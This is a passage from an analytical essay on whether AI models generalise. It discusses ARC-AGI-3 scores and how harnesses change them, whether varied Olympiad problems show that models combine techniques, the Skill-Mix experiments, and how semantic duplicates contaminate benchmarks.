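Chollet's paper also introduced a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not write the solutions into their programs.

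The winners of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The foundation believes that developers had by then trained leading models on a very large number of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. It cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score.

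In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the first major change of format since 2019 according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition. The test consists of small games on a 64 by 64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. To score each level, the number of actions a capable human needed is divided by the number the system needed, and the result is squared, so a system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

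The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private ones harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The designers tested games for similarity, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This test is a rough practical version of Chollet's measure of program length.

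The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but the designers kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

AI models did far worse at first. The April version of the foundation's report lists the best score at release as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, before the rescoring, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When the foundation studied 160 runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, it found that they often mistook new games for old ones. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, according to The Decoder's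 *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. One would expect this from a system that can only handle tasks fairly close to familiar examples.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The newest scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a small technology outlet's article about results the foundation released on 4 December.

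| System | Date of report | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Why the harness matters so much

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move, so the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long record with a summary.

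OpenAI had complained in July that the official set-up forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again at every move. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of its earlier moves. When the model kept its reasoning and older messages were summarised instead of dropped, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This doesn't show that it was better than Claude Opus 5, as some comparisons suggested, because Opus 5's 30.2% was an official score, and the foundation never uses the easier public games for official scores.

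The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that record-keeping matters a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with reasoning set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and 35.2% with the Standard harness. Those runs should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from a better record of the game.

A harness can also contain the developers' own solution to the test. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, a harness from Duke University raised the score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. Most of the relevant skill evidently came from the people who designed the harness around games they knew. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet excludes such software but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers. OpenAI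 uses retained reasoning and compaction in its ordinary products, and people who play the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Astra's result is very different from Duke's, because its 99.9% covers a whole set of private games.

The Standard harness remains the fairer basis for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since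 the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Whether a public format can stay unanticipated

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but publishing a test makes this very difficult. The foundation's report distinguishes task-specific overfitting, in which developers prepare a system for particular games, from domain-specific overfitting, in which they prepare it for games of the same general kind. Keeping games private prevents task-specific overfitting. The foundation's only defence against domain-specific overfitting is to refuse to list systems it knows were specially prepared, and it cannot inspect what companies train on.

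Claude Opus 5 illustrates the problem, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. ARC Prize credited its ARC-AGI-3 score to stronger logical reasoning. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, its improvement over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that the game was not very new to it. In another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of this type, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Witness is only one private benchmark, and a model could improve unevenly for other reasons.

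A published format can therefore keep its individual tasks new but not its type of task. The low scores of March 2026 came closest to showing how models handle a test that nobody had prepared for, although they probably understated the models' ability because the models lost their reasoning between moves. The IMO's type of task stopped being new long ago, since its papers have been accumulating since 1959. Its committees also look for problems in a recognisable style, whereas the foundation deliberately made its private games unlike the public ones. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence of developer-aware generalisation than a high score at the IMO. The foundation keeps replacing its test to address the problem, and Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

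### Contestants who train, and models with the same parameters

Human contestants also prepare for the IMO, often for years and with past papers. If preparation disqualifies a model, it seems to disqualify most medallists too. Chollet replies that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using a general ability, which they could also have used to learn many other things. A machine may have reached the same level by a method that works only for chess.

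Chollet would therefore compare how much experience each learner needed to reach the same level. A student who solves five problems a day for five years works through about 9,000, while AlphaProof practised on millions. Chollet argues that millions of years of evolution give the student little advantage here, because evolution passes on only a small amount of very general knowledge, such as how objects behave, and no Olympiad techniques.

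This reply makes the Olympiad results harder to dismiss, because preparation is no longer a reason to say that a system has not generalised at all. A system that needed a lot of preparation may still have generalised to the new problems, only less efficiently. The reply also applies to people, so a medal won after years of expert coaching is weaker evidence of general ability than the same medal won by a student who had barely practised.

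The other objection is that this definition seems to make generalisation a fact about a model's past and not about the model itself. Suppose two companies end up with models that have identical parameters, but only one company had the IMO in mind. The two models would write the same proofs, yet only the one from the company that never thought about the contest could count as handling a kind of task that its developers had not foreseen.

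Chollet's formal definition removes part of this difficulty. It measures what is in the initial system and what training adds, so knowledge that stays in the developers' heads makes no difference. The system's training history still matters, because the same finished model could result from a little training or a great deal. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how efficiently something learns, since two students can know the same amount of mathematics at the end of a year even if one learned it in a month.

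For someone who wants to know what a finished model can do, its development history matters only as evidence. Nobody can test a model on every kind of task, so people must judge from the tasks they have tried, and a success that the developers worked towards is a less representative sample than one they did not expect. The two identical models would do equally well on any further test, and once somebody had tested them on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, it would no longer matter which company had the IMO in mind.

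## Whether solving problems that need many different techniques shows generalisation

Much of the case for the Olympiad results rests on the variety of the problems. A model that only imitated worked examples should fail an exam in which almost every problem requires a different idea, and the best models no longer fail it. The argument has five steps:

1. The class of Olympiad problems is wide.
2. Different problems in it need different techniques, meaning reusable methods of solution, such as finding an invariant (a quantity that stays the same at every step of a process).
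3. No solution that a system stored in training fits a new problem.
4. A system that solves new problems must therefore be able to select, adapt and combine techniques.
5. That ability is generalisation.

On this argument, a model can generalise even if it has technique coverage, meaning that its training included every technique the exam requires. The generalisation would be across combinations, because a new problem combines familiar techniques in a way the model has not seen.

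### How varied the problems are

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) contains 30,676 Olympiad problems with official solutions, from 143 competitions in 47 countries, sorted into 68 types. But Olympiad problems are limited to school mathematics, and some tests cover less of it than others. The benchmark in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) has 400 Olympiad problems with short answers. Its number theory and combinatorics problems cover the most topics, while its geometry problems mostly ask for an angle or a length because a short-answer test can't include proofs.

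A system that succeeds on a wide class of problems may still be better at some kinds than others. When Wen and colleagues tested models on 6,400 of their problems, GPT-5 solved 80.3% in algebra but 61.1% in geometry. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, solved 83.7% in algebra and 74.6% in geometry. Newer models may have closed these gaps. A single IMO paper could hardly reveal them, because it has only one or two problems from each area.

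The problems on a single IMO exam look very different from each other. The main ideas below come from *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026), which gives solutions to all six problems. Epoch AI used Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for the 2025 exam.

| Problem | Task | Main ideas in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove that a process on a blackboard always ends with the same number | Prime factors, Euclid's algorithm |
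| 2 | Prove that two distances in a triangle figure are equal | A theorem about the lengths a circle cuts off on lines through one point |
| 3 | Find the best way to cut a stick that two players will share | The pigeonhole principle (with more objects than boxes, two share a box), a graph |
| 4 | Decide which angles a player can force by cutting up a triangle | A property that the opponent can always preserve |
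| 5 | Find all functions that satisfy two inequalities | Applying the function to its own output repeatedly |
| 6 | Prove that a sequence of integers repeats its pattern | Showing that large primes make no difference |

How much the techniques differ depends on how narrowly one defines them. Problems 1 and 4 belong to different areas, but both solutions use a property that holds after every move. In Problem 4, the opponent can always keep a triangle in which no angle is a whole multiple of the target angle. If "try small cases, guess the pattern and prove it" counts as one technique, a handful of techniques may cover the whole exam. If a technique is as narrow as the key fact in one solution, every problem has its own, and no system could have learned it beforehand. The argument that solving such varied problems shows generalisation only works for techniques between these extremes, which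 are common enough to learn from old problems but too specific for one of them to solve a whole paper.

People have listed techniques at roughly this level. *CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of discrete mathematics problems, labels each solution with the techniques used in its steps. The labels follow the curriculum of the Iranian Informatics Olympiad and divide 13 topics into 89 techniques. One of them is "stars and bars", a method for counting the ways to put identical objects into different boxes.

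The word "need" in the second premise is too strong, though. Chen solves Problem 5 in two ways, one of which uses calculus. The same long calculation with coordinates also solves many geometry problems that seem unrelated, so a system that is good at algebra can solve them without the separate ideas their setters had in mind. In a small example, Bradford invented a problem and solved it in about forty minutes, and GPT-6 then found a much cleaner solution by a different approach in about three. Alternative solutions like these make it harder to infer from the variety of the problems how many techniques a system can use. They also make it less likely that the model was reciting the setter's solution.

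### One problem in full

Problem 1 of 2026 shows what combining techniques involves. The official statement from the IMO (2026) begins with 2026 integers greater than 1 on a blackboard, not necessarily different. In a move, Confucius chooses two integers m and n, both greater than 1, from different places on the board. He replaces them with

gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm the least common multiple. He continues for as long as he can. Contestants have to prove that:

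- (a) whatever he chooses, after finitely many moves exactly one integer M on the board is greater than 1
- (b) the value of M does not depend on his choices

A small case helps. The gcd of 12 and 18 is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the first move leaves 6 and 36/6 = 6. The next move takes 6 and 6, whose gcd and lcm are both 6, and leaves 6 and 1:

12, 18 → 6, 6 → 6, 1

The result here is the gcd of the starting numbers, but M is not always their gcd. For example, 4 and 9 have a gcd of 1, but one move turns them into 1 and 36.

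In part (a), the product of the two new numbers is lcm(m, n) = mn / gcd(m, n). If the gcd is greater than 1, the product of all the numbers on the board falls. If the gcd is 1, that product stays the same, but the board gains a 1, and Confucius never removes a 1 because he only chooses larger numbers. The product is a positive whole number that never rises, so it can fall only finitely many times. There can be at most 2026 ones, so the moves that add a 1 must also run out. The process therefore stops, which happens only when fewer than two numbers greater than 1 remain. At least one such number always remains, because each move leaves a pair whose product is greater than 1.

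Part (b) becomes easy once the solver looks at one prime at a time. Write 12 as 2² × 3¹ and 18 as 2¹ × 3². Suppose a prime p appears x times in one of the chosen numbers and y times in the other, with x no larger than y. The gcd contains p to the smaller power, x, and the lcm to the larger, y. Dividing the lcm by the gcd subtracts the exponents, so the move does this:

(x, y) → (x, y − x)

This is a step of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the gcd of two whole numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The step preserves the gcd because any number that divides both x and y also divides y − x, and any number that divides both x and y − x also divides y. The other 2024 exponents of p don't change, so the gcd of all 2026 exponents stays the same. At the end every number except M is 1, which has exponent 0, so the exponent of p in M is the gcd of the exponents of p in the starting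 numbers, whatever moves Confucius made.

For 12 and 18, the exponents of 2 go from (2, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). The exponents of 3 go from (1, 2) to (1, 1) to (1, 0), so M = 2 × 3 = 6. For 16 and 64, which are 2⁴ and 2⁶, the exponents go from (4, 6) to (4, 2) to (2, 2) to (2, 0), so M = 2² = 4, although the gcd of 16 and 64 is 16.

| Step | Standard technique | What the solver had to find |
|---|---|---|
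| Show that the process stops | Look for a quantity that can change in only one direction | The product alone isn't enough, but the number of 1s rises whenever the product stays the same |
| Simplify the move | Work with one prime at a time | The move becomes a subtraction |
| Show that M is always the same | Look for an invariant | The invariant is the gcd of the exponents, not of the numbers |
| Prove the invariant | Euclid's algorithm | The argument for two numbers extends to 2026 |

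Everything in the middle column is ordinary Olympiad training, including the change to single primes, which is a textbook step. *gcd lcm*, a teaching page for programming contests, warns students against remembering that gcd × lcm = ab while missing that the real argument is about each prime. The right-hand column is short, as one would expect of the easiest problem of the day. But at least for this problem, knowing all four techniques is not enough, because a solver would still have to make the connections in that column.

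### Whether an old solution could do the work

A system might still have found most of the connections in an old solution. Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways two problems can resemble each other. In *invariance*, they are the same problem in a different notation or form. In *resonance*, they share an idea or a proof strategy. In *affinity*, they share only a subject, such as prime numbers. A stored solution fits a new problem only in the case of invariance, when the training data contains a duplicate of the problem. A problem that no stored solution fits can still resonate strongly with an old one.

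One such relative of Problem 1 is Problem 6 of the algebra and number theory round at HMMT (2026), a contest held in February. The numbers from 1 to 2100 are on a board, and Mark repeatedly replaces two numbers a and b with gcd(a, b) and lcm(a, b). For each prime, his move puts the smaller exponent in the gcd and the larger in the lcm, so it only rearranges the exponents. Confucius's move in Problem 1 subtracts exponents, and because of this small change a solution copied from the HMMT problem would fail. Mark's moves never change the product of the two numbers, because gcd × lcm = ab, so a falling product can't show that his process stops. They also preserve the whole list of exponents for each prime, whereas Confucius's moves preserve only the gcd of that list.

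The HMMT problem would still have been useful to someone attempting the IMO problem five months later, since it suggests looking at single primes. It could have been in the training data of Claude Opus 5, whose knowledge cutoff is May 2026, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it was. Human contestants also recognise similar problems. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* suspected that well-read medallists often find one or two problems similar to ones they have seen, but that these still require a lot of reasoning.

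An experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some idea of how much a solved relative helps. Experts matched 35 Olympiad problems with 35 others that shared an idea. In one pair, a Chinese problem asks for a proof that a product of 2,014 consecutive integers can't equal a product of 4,028 consecutive integers. Its Russian partner asks for a similar proof about products of a billion and two million consecutive numbers. Seven models attempted the problems alone, then with the related problem and its official solution in the prompt. Human graders marked the answers, and these are the results for five of the models:

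| Model | Alone | With a related solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 52.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 15.1% | 16.7% |

With only 35 problems, most of these scores have standard errors of five to eight points, so few of the changes mean much on their own. The bottom row is still informative because Phi-4, a weak model, hardly improved when given a related solution. It should have improved a great deal if the related solution supplied most of what a model needs to solve the problem. Having a solution and being able to adapt it therefore seem to be separate, which supports the fourth premise.

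*EEFSUVA* (2025), another Olympiad benchmark, makes a stronger claim about combinatorics. It describes these problems as non-algorithmic by design and says a solver must often create the necessary structure on the spot instead of retrieving it from earlier examples. That is plausible for the tiling problem that neither gold-medal model solved in 2025. It fits Problem 1 of 2026 less well, because the structure there has been known for more than two thousand years and the solver only has to recognise it.

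### Counting the combinations

Supporters of the argument can add a calculation. Suppose there are 200 Olympiad techniques and each problem combines three of them. The number of possible combinations is

(200 × 199 × 198) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,313,400

Even if each of Wen and colleagues' 30,676 problems used a different combination, they would cover only 2.3% of all combinations. A model trained on all of these problems would meet mostly unfamiliar combinations on a new exam, so it could not succeed by having practised each combination.

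The figure of 200 is only an illustration. The 89 techniques in *CombiGraph-Vis*, which cover discrete mathematics alone, give 113,564 combinations of three. The size of the training set matters just as much. Developers can generate far more problems than people have written, and AlphaProof trained on millions. If three million practice problems each used a random combination of three techniques from the 200, about 90% of the 1,313,400 combinations would appear at least once, though only about twice each on average. If each problem combined four techniques, there would be almost 65 million combinations, and three million problems could cover fewer than 5% of them. The calculation therefore supports the argument much more strongly for problems that combine many techniques than for those that combine few.

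Another doubt about the fourth premise is that a model may not select techniques at all, but try one combination after another until something works. DeepMind's account in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes "parallel thinking", in which Gemini Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once before it answers. But Claude Opus 5 had at most 256,000 tokens for each attempt in 2026. If testing a combination took only 1,000 tokens, it could have tested 256 of them, which by the same numbers is about one in 5,000 of the possible combinations. A blind search would almost always have run out of tokens before finding one that worked. The model must therefore have had some way to choose promising combinations, unless there are so few promising ones that it could just try the usual candidates.

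### The Skill-Mix experiments

Arora and Goyal made a similar argument about language in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), before reasoning models existed. They were responding to the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine pieces of text according to how often they occurred together in the training data. They assumed that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, and that prediction errors fall at the known rate as models and training sets grow. From these assumptions they proved that a model's competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills.

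They also used the counting argument. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, far more than any training set could contain. A model that is competent at even 10% of them must be competent at many that it never saw. The theory doesn't require a list of the skills, but it assumes that texts draw on them at random.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could combine language skills. They randomly picked k skills from a list of 101 and one topic from a list of 100, then asked a model for a short text on that topic that used all the skills. One task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a *modus ponens* (an inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). A model received full marks if its text used every skill correctly, kept to the topic and the length limit, and made sense. It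 had three attempts at each of 100 random combinations, and the best one counted.

OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, got full marks on 94% of two-skill combinations, 52% of four-skill combinations and 29% of six-skill combinations. GPT-3.5 got full marks on 8% of four-skill combinations. Yu and colleagues made the test harder by removing 17 common skills and giving no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4's scores fell to 12% for five skills and 8% for six.

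These low scores are enough for the argument. The expected share of combinations that appear somewhere in the training text is at most

p_s^k × p_t × L

where p_s is the average frequency of a skill, p_t that of a topic and L the number of sentences. Yu and colleagues estimated from a public collection of training text that these were at most 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion. For five skills the formula gives about 0.07. GPT-4 succeeded on 0.12 of the combinations, so even if it had seen as many as possible of those it got right, about 40% of its successes were new. For six skills the formula gives about 0.001 against a success rate of 0.08, so nearly all the successes were new.

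The formula assumes that skills occur independently, and Yu and colleagues checked this only for pairs. Real texts surely violate the assumption to some extent, since an essay with one rhetorical device probably has others. The conclusion is fairly safe at six skills, where a third of the successes would still be new even if the estimate were fifty times too low, but it is fragile at five. GPT-4 was also the grader, though the researchers checked samples by hand and found that human graders disagreed with each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's.

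These texts are weaker evidence about mathematics. A writer can put a metaphor in one sentence and an inference in the next without either depending much on the other, but the techniques in a proof must fit together exactly. Working with single primes was useful in Problem 1 only because it turned the move into a step of Euclid's algorithm. So the experiments show that a 2023 model could combine familiar skills in new ways, but not that it could do so when each skill had to supply what the next required. Preliminary results also suggested that training on such texts could raise the scores somewhat. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) then trained models on texts that combined up to three skills and tested them on up to five, including skills absent from that training. Controlled tests like this can establish that a model is producing combinations it was not trained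 on, while counting the possible combinations only makes this likely.

### Why real problems may be less varied

However, contest problems aren't random combinations of techniques. Most of the 1,313,400 combinations would make no sense as problems, and setters reuse the ones that do. For example, invariants often appear in problems about a process on a blackboard, and prime factors in questions about divisors. If a few hundred combinations account for most problems, a model can practise each of them many times.

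Contests from 2026 make it easy to believe that combinations of techniques recur. Like the IMO and HMMT problems, Problem 4 of the Balkan Mathematical Olympiad, BMO (2026), has a blackboard on which a move replaces two numbers. Here a and b become (a − b)² / (a + b) and 4ab / (a + b), which add up to (a + b)² / (a + b) = a + b, so the sum of the numbers on the board is an invariant. In Problem 2 of the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, EGMO (2026), a player repeatedly replaces a single number on a blackboard. Four contests in six months used the same format, and an invariant helps in at least three of them. These examples are hand-picked, however, and there seems to be no published count of how often such combinations recur.

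Full marks on one paper don't rule out this explanation, because a system that can't handle rare combinations could still get a perfect score fairly often. Suppose that common combinations account for 90% of IMO problems, and that a model can solve all of these but no others. If the problems are independent, it has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of solving all six on a paper. If common combinations account for only 70%, the chance is about 12%.

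The 2025 results were even easier to explain this way. Epoch AI notes that the five problems the models solved were rated 25 or less on Chen's difficulty scale, while the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Since models earned full marks in 2026, the explanation now has to hold for difficult problems too, which is less likely because proposals are screened.

Even if problems cluster around common combinations of techniques, solving a new one still requires some generalisation. The Balkan problem and Problem 1 both combine a blackboard process with an invariant, but the sum that solves one is useless in the other. Practice on this combination teaches a solver to look for an invariant, but the solver must still find one that works in the new problem. Clustering would therefore mean that success shows a narrower generalisation, to new details within familiar combinations rather than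 to new combinations.

### The dispute over a "general domain"

Two commenters on LessWrong argued in 2025 about what such success implies beyond contests. The more optimistic one had called the IMO a "somewhat general domain". He meant that the mental moves in Olympiad problems are not especially strange compared with those in other technical problems. The problems are also close to the limit of human ability, and marking a proof written in ordinary language is less clear-cut than checking a number. Many technical problems share these features, so he concluded that similar training methods would probably work for them without much larger models.

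He did not claim that Olympiad success already amounts to general intelligence. He accepted that school mathematics with some Olympiad additions is a fairly narrow set of techniques, but he expected the sets used in other technical fields to be larger, not different in kind. He also thought that models would need to keep learning as they work to solve harder problems, where people spend months developing new specialised ideas.

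The other commenter objected to calling the domain general, because the label doesn't help to explain partial success. A system that can do everything in a general domain is generally capable. But a system that can do half of it may have an incomplete general competence, or it may be competent in one sub-domain and incompetent in the rest. He compared this to self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Evolution produced human intelligence through something like self-play, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, also learned by self-play. It does not follow that AlphaZero's self-play has most of the power of evolution's, which was far richer.

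This objection is right that success at the IMO doesn't show competence in mathematics as a whole, because Olympiad problems are selected to have known, short solutions that use school-level tools. It is a much weaker objection to the optimist's prediction about training methods, which could be true even if the models of 2025 were competent only at Olympiad problems. A weak point in his prediction is the claim that other toolkits differ only in size. Counting techniques can't establish this, because fields may also differ in how long their problems take, how vague the problems are and whether anyone can check the answers. Another participant made the related point that IMO problems don't represent real-world tasks very well.

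### Three conclusions that the argument runs together

The fifth premise, that the ability to select, adapt and combine techniques is generalisation, is true by definition as long as it refers to generalisation from old Olympiad problems to new ones. Difficulties arise when people use the same word for two larger claims.

There is good evidence for the narrowest claim, that a system generalises within the class of Olympiad problems. Models have solved new problems whose solutions required connections that the techniques alone don't supply, and a blind search would have been too slow to find those solutions. It is still uncertain how unusual a combination of techniques can be before models fail.

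A larger claim is that the system has a general method that would also work outside the class. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, contrasted the company's 2025 model with earlier systems for games such as Go and poker, each of which took researchers years to develop. But OpenAI's claim that it used general-purpose techniques is about how it trained the model. A general training method can produce narrow systems. DeepMind, for example, used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, Go and shogi but trained a separate network for each game. To show that the model's own way of solving problems is general, researchers would have to test the same model on other kinds of problems.

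The variety of Olympiad problems gives very little support to the broadest claim, that the system is generally able. Bradford's experience suggests that ability can fail to generalise even within Olympiad mathematics. He thinks the best AI is now probably better than any individual at solving contest problems, but he finds that this skill carries over poorly to writing good ones. Setters use the same techniques as solvers but also have to judge which questions are worth asking, which IMO scores don't measure.

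## New problems, hidden duplicates and altered copies

A test measures success on unseen samples only if the training data contains neither its items nor their equivalents. The presence of either is called contamination, and it can happen even when nobody has copied the test.

The first problem of the 2025 AIME is an example. Contestants had to find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, which equals

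9(b + 7) − 56

So b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for similar problems and found a Quora question about the bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A model that had trained on an answer to that question would only have needed to translate the notation.

### Exact duplicates, semantic duplicates and resemblance

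An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words. A text that merely resembles the test item shares its subject or vocabulary, but learning from it isn't enough to solve the item.

| Relation to the AIME problem | Example of a training text | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The same problem on a page of past papers, with its answer | The number 70 |
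| Semantic duplicate | The Quora question, with an answer | The whole solution in other notation |
| Resemblance | An exercise on writing 97 in base 5 | How number bases work |

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes more general tasks and texts that supply the key insight. In one of their examples, the benchmark task is to write a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists). The benchmark's own solution loops over a stack of unfinished lists, while a function in the training data does the same task by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs have hardly any lines in common, but a model that had learned the training version could do the benchmark task.

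This definition is broad, and in mathematics it is unclear which problems count as duplicates. The HMMT blackboard problem uses much of the insight needed for Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO, but its solution doesn't work there, so one judge might call it a duplicate and another might call it only a related problem.

### Why filters miss semantic duplicates

Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data with filters that match strings of text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 consecutive words that also appeared in a test item, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for 50 consecutive matching characters. The AIME problem and the Quora question share neither, so both filters would leave the Quora question in the training data. Matching shorter strings would not help much, because a filter that deleted every text containing "find the sum of all" would remove a lot of ordinary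 mathematics and still miss the duplicate.

Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and tested them on semantic duplicates they had already found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. All the filters together removed 10.9% of those and 0.6% of the duplicates for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The procedure that Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 caught less than 1% of either set. These filters are designed to find copied text, so semantic duplicates may remain in the training data even when a developer reports having filtered out a benchmark.

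### Searching the training data of an open model

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, a language model whose developers published its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes in total.

To find texts with similar content, they used a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. For a test item with embedding a and a training text with embedding b, the measure is

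cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. High similarity can still mean only a shared topic, so a language model then judged up to 100 close matches per test item from each of the five training datasets. A stronger model checked the pairs that the first had accepted.

The study found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure was 78% in the first version and is still 77.5% in an appendix to the latest one, but these differences don't affect the argument.

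Spiesberger and colleagues call the figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining text and the judge missed some true duplicates. False duplicates also matter, because one is enough to count a problem as duplicated. If a judge wrongly accepted just 1% of unrelated pairs, a set of 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false duplicate 63% of the time. On 190 human-labelled pairs, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The second check was meant to remove such errors, and the accuracy of the 76% figure depends on how many remained. It is safer to count only the closest match, which was a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems and about 90% of MBPP exercises.

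Duplicates were also more common for the easier CodeForces problems, as we would expect if many were written independently. Far more people have written a function to flatten a list than have solved a hard contest problem.

The search also found exact copies. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic grids in which clues determine who owns what, and at least 49.5% of its puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers had nevertheless reported a ZebraLogic score, an error they have since corrected. The copies probably explain only part of the model's progress on the benchmark, because its score rose from 18% to 28.4% in a training stage without duplicates and then to 32.9% in the stage with them.

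### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how much duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3, training the finished model further on a small set of duplicates of items from one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on the original items from both halves, and on a related benchmark as a control.

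One of the three was MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries in which the reader has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. A program generated each story from a tree of facts, such as each suspect's motive and opportunity. The researchers could therefore easily produce semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree or changing branches that don't affect the answer.

| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
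|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories from the same trees | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
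| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

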